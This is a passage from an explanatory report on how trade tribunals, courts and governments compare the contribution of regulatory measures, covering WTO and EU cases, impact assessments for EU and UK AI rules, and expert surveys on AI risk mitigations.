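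Brazil still lost the case, because Article XX also forbids governments to apply a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries. Brazilian companies had obtained court orders that let them import used tyres and retread them. *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, a summary by the US trade representative's office, records that the Appellate Body held that these imports made the ban discriminatory. Brazil also exempted some retreads from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc. The judges assessed the ban's contribution as if this exemption did not exist, although they noted that the panel could have assessed the resulting partial ban instead. Assessing a measure with its exemptions gives a more accurate picture of what it achieves, since every exemption lowers its coverage.

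### Is the weighing too opaque?

The European Communities complained that the panel claimed to have weighed the relevant factors but "has not actually done it". The Appellate Body replied that weighing is "a holistic operation", in which a panel examines each factor and then considers them together to reach an overall judgement.

This reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. The judges gave no weights and no threshold for a material contribution, so another panel could reach the opposite result from the same facts without making an identifiable mistake. Countries are also free to define their own level of protection, which adds to the problem. Once Brazil had chosen the lowest possible risk, almost any alternative that left some waste tyres behind would fall short.

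The panel's qualitative method can still be defended. Lives and lost trade have no agreed common unit, and requiring numbers would favour measures whose effects are easy to count. The United States opposed a duty to quantify, even though it supported several of Europe's other arguments. The panel also set out each step of its reasoning, so Europe could challenge the steps one at a time, as it did with the claim that Brazilian tyres were fit to retread. The method may be enough for a decision about one measure, but it is of little use for ranking several measures that all make a "material" contribution.

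### Plain packaging and the equivalent contribution

A separate treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, covers mandatory rules about products, including their packaging. Under Article 2.2, such a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The complaining country must make the initial case. It can try to show that the rule restricts trade and contributes nothing to the objective. Otherwise it usually proposes an alternative, which must restrict trade less, be reasonably available, and make an *equivalent* contribution.

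Australia has required plain, uniform packs for all tobacco products since December 2012. It expected the packs to be less attractive, to make health warnings more effective and to mislead fewer people about the dangers of smoking. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged the rule, and a WTO panel reported in 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the WTO Appellate Body ruled on their appeals in *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* (2020).

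The effect of plain tobacco packs was hard to measure because Australia introduced larger graphic warnings at the same time, and already had advertising bans and rising taxes. Both sides hired many experts to try to measure it. The Australian foreign ministry's *Executive Summary of Australia's Appellee Submission* (2018) counts nearly 30 expert reports on econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data, and nearly 25 on public health, psychology and behaviour.

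The panel first reviewed research from before the law and found it reasonable to expect that plain packs would influence "at least some consumers". It then examined what happened after the law, including people's reactions to the packs, smoking rates and cigarette sales. The data were consistent with a fall in smoking caused by plain packs and larger warnings together, but the panel could not isolate the effect of the packs. It concluded that plain packs made a "meaningful contribution" in combination with Australia's other tobacco controls. The Appellate Body upheld this finding, although it read the panel as describing a rather modest effect.

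Evidence of this kind is also consistent with the larger warnings having caused most of the fall, so the burden of proof mattered a lot. Australia's opponents had to show that plain packs contributed nothing or that an alternative was better, so Australia did not have to show how much of the fall was due to the packs. The Appellate Body also noticed that Honduras and the Dominican Republic were inconsistent in their appeal, because they wanted more weight on actual results on health but more weight on expected results on trade.

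On appeal, the two countries defended raising the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 and raising tobacco taxes as alternatives to plain packaging. The panel had found that each could make a meaningful contribution, but not an equivalent one, because neither changed the design of the packs. It also found that swapping plain packs for either alternative would weaken Australia's combined policy.

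The Appellate Body rejected both reasons. Australia's objective was to improve public health by reducing smoking. Less attractive packs were only a means to that objective, and the panel had earlier refused to treat them as part of it. If a government could define its objective as whatever its measure does directly, no alternative would be equivalent.

In its argument about the combined policy, the panel counted the same benefit twice. In an invented example, plain packs cut smoking by 1% alone and by 2% alongside the other controls, and a tax rise cuts it by 2%. The panel's approach would in effect use the 2% figure to call the packs' contribution meaningful, and then count their interaction with the other controls again as a reason to prefer them to the tax. The Appellate Body called this illogical. A fair comparison would add each option to the same set of other controls and compare the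 total reductions in smoking.

A government could even set the tax to reduce smoking by as much as the packs do. The parties agreed that the price elasticity of demand for tobacco was around 0.4, so a 10% price rise reduces purchases by about 4%. To match a 2% cut in smoking, the tax would have to raise prices by roughly 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5%.

The Appellate Body did not accept that the Brazilian tyre case supported the panel's reasoning. It pointed out that the measures rejected in that case were already part of Brazil's policy, whereas a higher age limit and a higher tax were stronger versions of existing measures that Australia had not yet adopted. The distinction is weak, because better enforcement, which also strengthens an existing measure, was among those rejected in the Brazilian case.

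Australia still won because the complainants had not shown that either alternative restricted trade less, according to *WTO Appellate Body Issues Reports on Australia's Packaging*, a summary from WITA, a Washington trade association. Imports supplied the whole Australian tobacco market, so any measure that cut smoking as much as the packs would also cut the volume of imports as much. One judge wrote separately that the appeal could have been resolved without examining the packs' contribution.

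### Proportionality and the price of alcohol

European Union courts use a similar test, called proportionality, when a national rule hinders trade between member states. The rule must be suitable, meaning it can help achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well. And its burden must not be out of proportion to its benefit, although judges often say little about this last step.

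The legal challenge to Scotland's minimum price for alcohol tested how much evidence a government needs to justify a measure. Greaves (2020), in *Case note C-333/14 Scotch Whisky Association and Others v Lord Advocate*, explains that the Scottish Parliament passed the law in 2012 because evidence showed that people drink less when alcohol costs more. The minimum was to be 50p per unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). A three-litre bottle of 7.5% cider contains 22.5 units, so it would cost at least £11.25, while drinks already above the minimum could keep their price. The Scotch Whisky Association and other industry bodies took the Scottish government to court before the law came into effect.

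The EU's Court of Justice ruled on minimum alcohol pricing in December 2015, when the United Kingdom was still in the EU. According to TaxLive's *Scotch Whisky Association*, it held that EU law would prohibit a minimum price if a less restrictive measure, such as higher alcohol duty, could achieve the aim. It left the national court to decide whether one could, after a detailed analysis of all the relevant factors. The Court did not accept that a tax could be rejected because it might also reduce alcohol misuse more broadly.

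The Court was more lenient about proof. The government had to support its choice with specific evidence, but did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well. The national court could also consider evidence that had appeared since the law was passed. This standard is sensible for a new measure, because nobody can have data on how a policy performs before any country has tried it in that form.

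Bartlett (2016), in *Minimum Unit Pricing for Alcohol May Not be a Proportionate Public Health Intervention*, doubted that Scotland's minimum price for alcohol would be judged proportionate, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in November 2017. The judges accepted that a minimum price would target the cheap, strong drinks that do most harm, while a general tax rise would also hit moderate drinkers. Munro and Dunne (2017), in *Alcohol pricing*, see the judgment as a guide to how far courts will respect the Scottish Parliament's discretion. The law would expire after six years unless the Parliament renewed it, which probably helped because it gave Scotland time to collect the missing evidence and a reason to examine it.

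### An exercise with two AI measures

Suppose a country requires developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, and forbids releasing a large model until an approved laboratory has tested it. Another government complains to the WTO on behalf of its developers. The four questions are a reasonable guide here, even though lawyers could argue about which trade agreement applies to an AI model, because the WTO's agreement on services includes a similar necessity test.

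| Question | Reporting duty | Pre-release test |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the interest | Very high, if the aim is to prevent catastrophes | The same |
| Contribution | Indirect, through what officials do with reports | More direct, through repairs or a refusal to release |
| Restrictiveness | Low: paperwork and some loss of secrecy | Higher: cost, delay and possibly no release |
| Likely alternative | A voluntary register | Acceptance of tests done in the developer's home country |

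To defend the reporting duty, the country would need a chain of reasoning like Brazil's, with evidence that dangerous training runs tend to exceed the threshold and that officials could recognise and stop one. It might try to reduce what it has to prove by defining its objective as knowing who trains large models. But after the plain packaging case, a tribunal could well treat that knowledge as a means and judge the duty by its contribution to the final objective.

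In the earlier hypothetical country, reporting cut the annual risk of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points on its own and by 0.6 once testing was in force. A tribunal that followed the plain packaging appeal would probably use the larger figure, because both rules apply. It should then measure any alternative to reporting alongside testing too. If a voluntary register would cut the risk by 0.1 points on its own and by 0.5 alongside testing, the tribunal would compare 0.6 with 0.5, and would have some room to decide whether they are equivalent.

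The testing rule would be harder to defend because it can stop a product from reaching the market, and the more a rule restricts trade, the more a tribunal expects it to achieve. The option of accepting home-country tests instead would be a serious challenge to the rule. If those tests are as thorough as local ones, accepting them would prevent just as much harm and spare developers a second round. The country would need evidence that the foreign tests are inadequate, such as a danger they don't cover. Even if the rule passed the necessity test, the country could still lose, as Brazil did, if it exempted its own companies' equally risky models.

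An EU court would consider much the same evidence if a member state adopted the two rules. A developer might propose that the state test only those models whose reports raise concerns, which would spare harmless models the delay. The state would then need evidence that reports alone cannot identify the dangerous models, but would not have to disprove every conceivable alternative. An expiry date would make thin evidence easier to excuse, as in Scotland.

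Under either test, the reporting duty would probably survive more easily because it burdens developers so little. But in the hypothetical country, it prevents only a third as much harm as testing when each rule is used alone. A government that chose the measures most likely to survive a legal challenge could therefore end up with the ones that contribute least.

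## How have governments compared options for AI rules?

Before a government chooses a measure, officials can compare options in a regulatory impact assessment. They define the problem and the objectives, list the options, including doing nothing, and estimate each option's effects against a baseline. They then score the options and name the one they prefer. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, scores options on four criteria: effectiveness, efficiency (what the results cost), coherence with other policies, and proportionality, meaning that an option goes no further than its objectives require.

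### Three methods of comparison

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Analysts usually give later years less weight and add all the years up:

net present value = Σ (benefits in year t − costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the discount rate, which is 3.5% a year in British assessments. Cost-effectiveness analysis leaves the outcome in its own unit and divides the cost by it, giving a figure such as the cost per serious incident prevented. Multi-criteria analysis scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

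The three methods can give different results. In an invented example, a reporting duty costs €10 million a year and prevents two serious incidents, while a testing mandate costs €60 million and prevents ten.

| Method | What the analyst has to assume | Reporting | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Nothing further | €5 million per incident | €6 million per incident |
| Cost-benefit | Each incident does €8 million of damage | +€6 million | +€20 million |
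| Multi-criteria | Scores out of 5 for safety (2 and 4) and for low cost (5 and 2), with equal weights | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Only cost-benefit analysis favours testing here. It would favour reporting too if each incident did €5.5 million of damage. Multi-criteria analysis would favour testing if safety had more than 60% of the weight.

Cost-effectiveness and multi-criteria analysis can both compare partial measures without putting a price on the harm. But cost-effectiveness analysis needs a count of one shared outcome, so it works poorly when one rule prevents injuries and another prevents discrimination. Multi-criteria analysis can use judgements where there are no data, which probably explains its appeal for AI. Its weights still act partly as a price. In the example, three points on the cost scale stand for €50 million a year, so equal weights implicitly value each point of safety at about €17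 million a year.

### The AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, compared five options. Three would impose the same requirements for matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Option 3 would apply them only to high-risk systems, such as software that manages critical utilities. Option 3+ would add voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and option 4 would apply the requirements to all AI.

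The assessment's scale runs from 0 (the same as the baseline) through + (partially better) and ++ (better) to +++ (much better). The table below converts its written verdicts to these symbols. The wording for option 4 on the single market is unclear, but ++ seems the most likely reading.

| Criterion | 1: Voluntary label | 2: Rules for particular sectors | 3: High-risk AI | 3+: High-risk AI plus codes | 4: All AI |
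|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that respect rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Governance and enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherent with EU policy | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Option 4 ranks first on safety and has the most plus signs across the four objectives, with ten against nine for option 3+. The Commission chose option 3+ because option 4 had by far the highest costs. It also argued that option 4 would bring "no or only small additional benefits", which is hard to reconcile with option 4's higher grades on two objectives. The likely explanation is that the grades reflect how many applications an option covers, and most of the extra applications covered by option 4 carry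 little risk. A step from ++ to +++ has no fixed size, so it can represent a large gain in safety or almost none.

Option 3+ scores higher than option 3 only on the single market, where the Commission expected the voluntary codes to increase trust. The Commission admitted that it didn't know how many companies would follow them. Option 1, a voluntary label, scored 0 on safety because there was likewise no guarantee that companies with risky applications would apply for it.

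Because options 3, 3+ and 4 share their binding requirements, the comparison between them is mostly about coverage. It doesn't rank the requirements, so it can't be used to tell whether human oversight, for example, contributes more than documentation, or to identify the most useful half of the AI Act.

The numbers are nearly all costs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), a body within the Commission that reviews draft assessments, attached the draft's estimates to its opinion:

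| Effect of the preferred option | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, one-off | €6,000–7,000 per application |
| Meeting the requirements, recurring | €5,000–8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application |
| National authorities | 1–25 full-time staff per member state |
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | "Not quantifiable" |

A note to the draft defines "not quantifiable" as impossible to calculate, with violations of fundamental rights as its example. That is fair for rights, which are hard to price, but too strong for physical safety, since governments routinely put a value on preventing deaths and injuries. The Commission's problem was that nobody knew how many deaths and injuries the law would prevent.

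An analyst in this position can still work out how large the benefit would need to be to cover the costs. The draft's costs total €14,000 to €22,500 per application in the first year, excluding audits of a company's quality management. If a serious failure does €1 million of damage on average, the requirements would cover their costs that year by preventing 1.4 to 2.3 failures per 100 applications. People who know the industry could at least debate whether that is plausible.

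The Board rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. It complained that the set of options was incomplete and dealt mainly with legal form and too little with content. It wanted a firm justification for the four practices that the law would ban and for the list of high-risk systems, and it asked how officials could reliably identify high risks in a technology that keeps changing. It also wanted to know what would count as success and which indicators would measure it.

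The Board approved a revised draft in March 2021. Its one remaining complaint was that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. Neither of the Board's opinions asked for an estimate of the harm avoided. The Board's scrutiny therefore pushed the Commission towards better cost figures, but the Commission still described the benefit that justified the law without quantifying it.

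### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compared three options using a multi-criteria analysis, with possible scores from −5 to +5. Option 1 would make it easier for victims to prove their case. Option 2 would add to option 1 strict liability (victims would not have to prove fault) for certain risky uses, possibly with compulsory insurance. Option 3 was option 1 with a later review of whether strict liability was needed.

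| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Avoiding different national rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compensation for victims | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 24 |

Effectiveness takes up three of the six rows, so it counts for half the total. To check whether this affected the result, the Commission averaged those three rows and gave all four main criteria equal weight. Option 2 then scored (3.67 + 4 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 3.42, while the others scored 4. Under a third set of weights, Option 2 scored 3.3.

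This check could not have changed the result, because option 2 does not beat the others on any row and so no set of weights could put it first. Its last place depends entirely on three one-point deductions, which the check did not change. The Commission made them mainly because it thought it was too early to know which uses of AI would need strict liability. Someone who disagreed, and who gave option 2 a 5 for compensation because victims would no longer have to prove fault, would get a total of 25 and rank it first.

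The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) had objected to the scores in an earlier draft. It found options 1 and 3 identical in substance, since the EU could review either one once it had better evidence. It told the Commission to score them equally on at least effectiveness, efficiency and coherence, because any other scoring "lacks credibility". One extra point for option 3 would have made it the sole winner in the final table, by 25 to 24, and readers could not have told from the total that no evidence supported that point.

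The multi-criteria analysis ruled out option 2 but scored options 1 and 3 equally, so the Commission openly treated the choice between them as political. It picked option 3 because the European Parliament and most non-business respondents wanted strict liability, and the promised review partly accommodated them.

The assessment did put a monetary value on some benefits. It estimated that the preferred option would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, assuming a 5% gain in the part of the market affected by legal uncertainty. It also estimated that insurance premiums would rise by only €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. The Board doubted these estimates because the economic study behind them had modelled different options. The Commission's research centre made the most detailed calculation, which covered robot vacuum cleaners.

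The draft had no estimate of how many victims were going without compensation, because most of the products were not yet on the market. Its table of benefits listed "safer AI systems" but left the amount blank. The Commission listed the proposed directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it expected no agreement, and later withdrew it.

### The United Kingdom's 2023 assessment

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology used cost-benefit analysis instead. Its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three forms of regulation with doing nothing, over ten years.

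| Option | Costs (£ million) | Benefits given a price (£ million) | Net present value (£ million) | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Do nothing | – | – | 0 | – |
| 1: Existing regulators follow advisory principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| 2: Regulators must take account of the principles, with central support | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| 3: A central regulator with rules like the AI Act's | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

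Doing nothing was the best option if only priced costs and benefits are counted. The government preferred option 2, so it must have based its choice on the unpriced benefits. Moving from option 1 to option 2 costs a net £184 million, so the government must have thought the additional unpriced benefits were worth at least that much. Moving on to option 3 costs another £7.2 billion, which it must have thought was more than the further benefits were worth. These limits are far apart and do not show how much the government valued safety, because the benefits include clearer rules for business as well as less harm.

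The benefits that do have a price come from a chain of assumptions about trust. For 2023, the calculation of extra consumer spending under options 1 and 2 was

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The 0.05 is the expected rise in public trust on a five-point scale, and 40% is the share of consumers' perceived risks that AI rules would affect. The 0.12 links perceived risk to people's intention to buy. The department took it from research on online shopping and rated it a weak assumption. The last two figures are the AI industry's revenue and its profit margin, and none of the five figures measures harm.

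The department made one estimate of harm avoided, as an illustration. It started from a study's estimate that workplace discrimination in the UK cost £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely, the benefit would be £127 million, which the department rounded to about £100 million. Both percentages are assumptions, and the department did not tie the result to a particular option or include it in the net present values.

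The department could not say what period the £100 million covered, because the original study was no longer available online. Option 2's net present value would still be about −£250 million if it delivered the benefit once, but about £480 million if it delivered £100 million every year for ten years, a discounted total of about £830 million.

The department wrote that no country's AI rules were mature enough to have been evaluated, so it relied on experts and on the people and companies affected. It rated each assumption red, amber or green, and several red ones are marked "No evidence to support this estimate". These include the share of AI companies that would act on the rules (50%, 80% and 100% under the three options) and the share of businesses using AI that would do so (5%, 10% and 40%). There were about 432,000 businesses using AI, so the 40% assumption brings about 173,000 of them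 into option 3. The very high cost of that option therefore depends partly on a guess, although a government reading only the summary would see a figure given to the nearest £100,000.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act to delay these duties until technical standards or other support tools were ready. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the standards were missing and that some countries had been slow to designate the authorities and assessment bodies the law relies on. The final amendments delayed the duties by 16 months for the first group, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for the second, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's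 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission published no impact assessment of these amendments. It called them technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could have compared a short delay with a long one, or a general delay with one limited to sectors that lacked standards. It did estimate that the proposal would save about €297 million to €433 million, and it expected no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights.

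A longer staff paper, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), was less categorical. It conceded that postponement could delay the benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely expensive. Its discussion of rights gave no figure for the loss. It expected no change in physical safety because the amendments left the systems covered and the substantive requirements unchanged. That reasoning leaves out timing, since a duty that starts 16 months late prevents nothing in those 16 months unless companies comply early.

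The Commission could have roughly estimated the cost of the delay, at least as a range. Suppose the duties would prevent €300 million of harm a year once companies could comply properly. A 16-month delay then costs €400 million. But standards and authorities would have been missing in August 2026, and the delay should be compared with those conditions. If the duties would have prevented only a quarter as much harm under them, the delay costs €100 million. The Commission's defence of the postponement amounts to claiming that the true figure is near the low end. That may well be right, but the Commission offered no estimate that anyone could check.

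Critics objected to both the effect on safeguards and the savings estimates. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other campaign groups, describes the changes as a rollback of safeguards before they apply. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package of digital amendments simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings.

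The Commission had already drawn criticism for skipping steps on other proposals. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* (2025) concerned three sets of proposals, on sustainability rules, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission had labelled them "urgent" to set aside consultations and impact assessments. The finding does not cover the AI amendments, which the Commission exempted on the different ground that they were technical.

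The postponement also leaves less time to collect evidence. The European Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. By then the high-risk duties will have applied for about two years at most, and possibly only a few months for some systems.

US states have a narrower procedure. In California, which passed the SB 53 disclosure law for frontier developers, fiscal committees estimate what a bill would cost the state. Legislators can use these estimates to see the price of a new office or register, but the estimates don't cover the harm the law might prevent.

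## Which measures do experts expect to help most?

Officials who assessed AI rules had almost no data on how much harm each option would prevent, so they relied heavily on judgement. Researchers have surveyed much larger groups of specialists. The first surveys asked people whether they agreed with a measure. Some later ones asked for probabilities, which come closer to estimating what a measure contributes.

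### Surveys of agreement

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. The survey listed 50 practices for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated how far they agreed that companies should adopt each practice, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

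On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices tied at 98%, including pre-deployment risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. All but one of the 51 respondents agreed with each of the seven, so the percentages can't rank them. The mean scores vary more. Pre-deployment risk assessment scored 1.9, while notifying a government body before release scored 0.9, among the five lowest. Such notification resembles a reporting duty, although it concerns a model's release rather than its training.

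Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording raised agreement. Outside audits are easy to support when nobody has specified who does them, how thorough they are or what happens if a model fails. Respondents also worked quickly, taking a median of 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating. People at AI companies agreed more strongly than academics (a mean of 1.54 against 1.16), perhaps because the list included practices that some companies already followed or planned to adopt.

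A practice can deserve support because it is cheap or decent, even if it prevents little harm. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, therefore asked a question closer to contribution, which was whether each measure would effectively reduce a particular risk. They drew up a list from the literature, tried out 37 measures on 15 people at a workshop, and settled on 27. They then invited 303 experts, of whom 76 completed the survey. Each expert rated every measure against four risks:

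- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattacks
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health
- harmful bias and discrimination

The experts also chose the combination of ten measures they thought would reduce these risks most. Uuk and colleagues used both sets of answers to select eight priority measures. Agreement varied by risk, so the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed that each measure would work.

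| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
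| Intolerable risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Incident reporting ranks first by its highest figure and ties for first with risk assessments by its lowest. The order of the other measures depends on which figure is used. Whistleblower protections rank third by their lowest figure and last by their highest, because experts thought they would help about equally with every risk. Filtering is joint last by its lowest figure but fourth by its highest, so a regulator who cared about only one risk might value it much more than one who cared about all four. Differences near the top are small. The highest figures for incident reporting and audits, 91% and 87%, differ by about three people out of 76.

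Three of the eight measures are forms of pre-deployment testing: risk assessments, third-party audits and outside assessment of a company's tests. Registration of large training runs was among the 27 measures but not the eight. Incident reporting differs from registration because a company tells others about something that has gone wrong or nearly did, rather than about a model it plans to train.

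Almost two thirds of the experts included third-party audits in their combination of ten measures, more than chose any other measure. Each of the eight priority measures appeared in more than 40% of the combinations, but an expert who picked ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37% of the time. Support for audits was well above that level, while support for a measure that only just passed 40% was barely higher than chance.

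Counting how often each measure appears in the experts' combinations doesn't show which measures they consider complements. Suppose half the experts choose audits together with whistleblower protections, and half choose filtering together with restrictions on access. All four measures get 50%, but a government that adopted audits and filtering would have a pair that nobody recommended. A few measures ranked differently in the combinations than in the separate ratings. Banning high-stakes uses ranked higher in the combinations, and giving outside researchers more access ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that some measures may help more in combination, but they warn that the changes may only reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

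### Why agreement is not the size of an effect

The share of experts who think a measure works is a poor guide to how well they think it works. Suppose 90% of experts believe measure A reduces a risk by 2%, while 60% believe measure B reduces it by 30%. If everyone else expects no effect, the average expected reduction is 1.8% for A (0.9 × 2%) and 18% for B (0.6 × 30%). An agreement survey would rank A well above B, although the experts on average expect B to reduce the risk ten times as much. Asking how strongly experts agree doesn't solve the problem, because someone can be quite certain that a measure has a small effect.

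Experts' comments in Uuk and colleagues' survey help explain why incident reporting scored highly. Many compared it with successful reporting systems in aviation. They saw more difficulties with audits, such as the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for independent, skilled auditors. Incident reporting is therefore probably the safer choice for an expert asked whether a measure would work, but that doesn't mean it would prevent more harm than audits.

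The instructions also inflated the scores. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. In the earlier formula (coverage × compliance × effect), this assumption sets compliance close to 100%, so the experts rated only the effect. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may therefore have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. Several participants objected that the benefits depended on large "ifs".

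Some measures are much harder to carry out well than others, so the assumption of good execution can change their ranking as well as raise their scores. Suppose incident reporting would remove 20% of a risk if companies reported everything promptly, and filtering would remove 15% if every company ran good filters. If companies report only 40% of what they should, because reports embarrass them, reporting removes 8%. If 90% of the risk comes from companies that do run good filters, filtering removes 13.5%, more than reporting does.

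The assumption especially favors audits, because a well-executed audit presumably finds any danger that exists, and whether auditors can do that is the main uncertainty about audits. Registration of training runs did not make the list of eight, although the assumption should have helped it too. Registration achieves nothing unless officials use the information well, and the experts were told to assume competent officials.

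The mix of respondents may also have affected the results. Only 7.9% of those who completed the survey worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the results include few views from people who would have to carry out the measures. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. At least 91% of respondents treated every measure as technically feasible, but that figure might have been lower if more engineers had taken part.

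### A forecast for biological safeguards

Probability forecasts avoid some of these problems because they can show how much experts expect a measure to help. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then revised their estimates for hypothetical scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, had gained certain abilities or governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

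| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added condition | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the package of safeguards | 0.4% |

The package has two parts. Under the first, the most capable AI models must have closed weights, and companies must protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Under the second, major economies require screening of DNA orders and customers.

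The contribution of the package follows from the three medians:

risk added by AI = 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 percentage points

risk removed by the package = 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points

share of the added risk removed = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89%

The package removes only 68% of the total risk (0.85 ÷ 1.25), since 0.3 percentage points of that risk would exist without the new AI ability. The 89% figure measures how well the package offsets the danger from AI. The 0.85-point reduction is more useful for comparing the package with other ways to prevent epidemics, such as better laboratory safety. Each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so the reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in the year. Analysts can't make such estimates from an agreement survey.

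The figure of 850 deaths avoided applies only if AI gives half of non-experts this ability. If the chance of that were 20%, the expected number of deaths avoided would be 170, plus the contribution from the other 80% of cases. The forecasters also considered a scenario in which AI helps 10% of non-experts make the virus, and they again expected the package to bring the risk close to 0.3%.

The 0.4% figure is for the whole package, so it doesn't show which part helps most. Screening alone might lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, with the rules for models adding only 0.1 points. Or the rules for models might achieve nearly all of the reduction, with screening adding 0.1 points. If a government could afford only one part, the first case would favor screening and the second would favor the rules for models.

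Subtracting one median from another also has a weakness, because the median, or middle answer, may come from a different expert under each condition. An example with three invented experts shows how misleading the result can be.

| Expert | Without the package | With the package | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| B | 1.25% | 1.1% | 0.15 points |
| C | 5.0% | 0.1% | 4.9 points |
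| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.15 points |

The two medians differ by 0.85 points, as in the real study, but the middle expert's own reduction is only 0.15. The real answers were probably less erratic, but it is still safer to summarise a package's effect by calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The largest recent survey covers far more risks but describes the measures only vaguely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to famous colleagues, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused only by misread questions.

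The experts considered two scenarios for the following five years and rated 24 risks in each. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

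Average severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44. A step on this scale has no fixed size, as with the plus signs in the AI Act's impact assessment. Level 3 covers up to 99 casualties and level 4 up to a million deaths, so a fall of 0.44 can't be converted into lives saved. The probabilities of catastrophe are easier to interpret.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
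|---|---|---|---|
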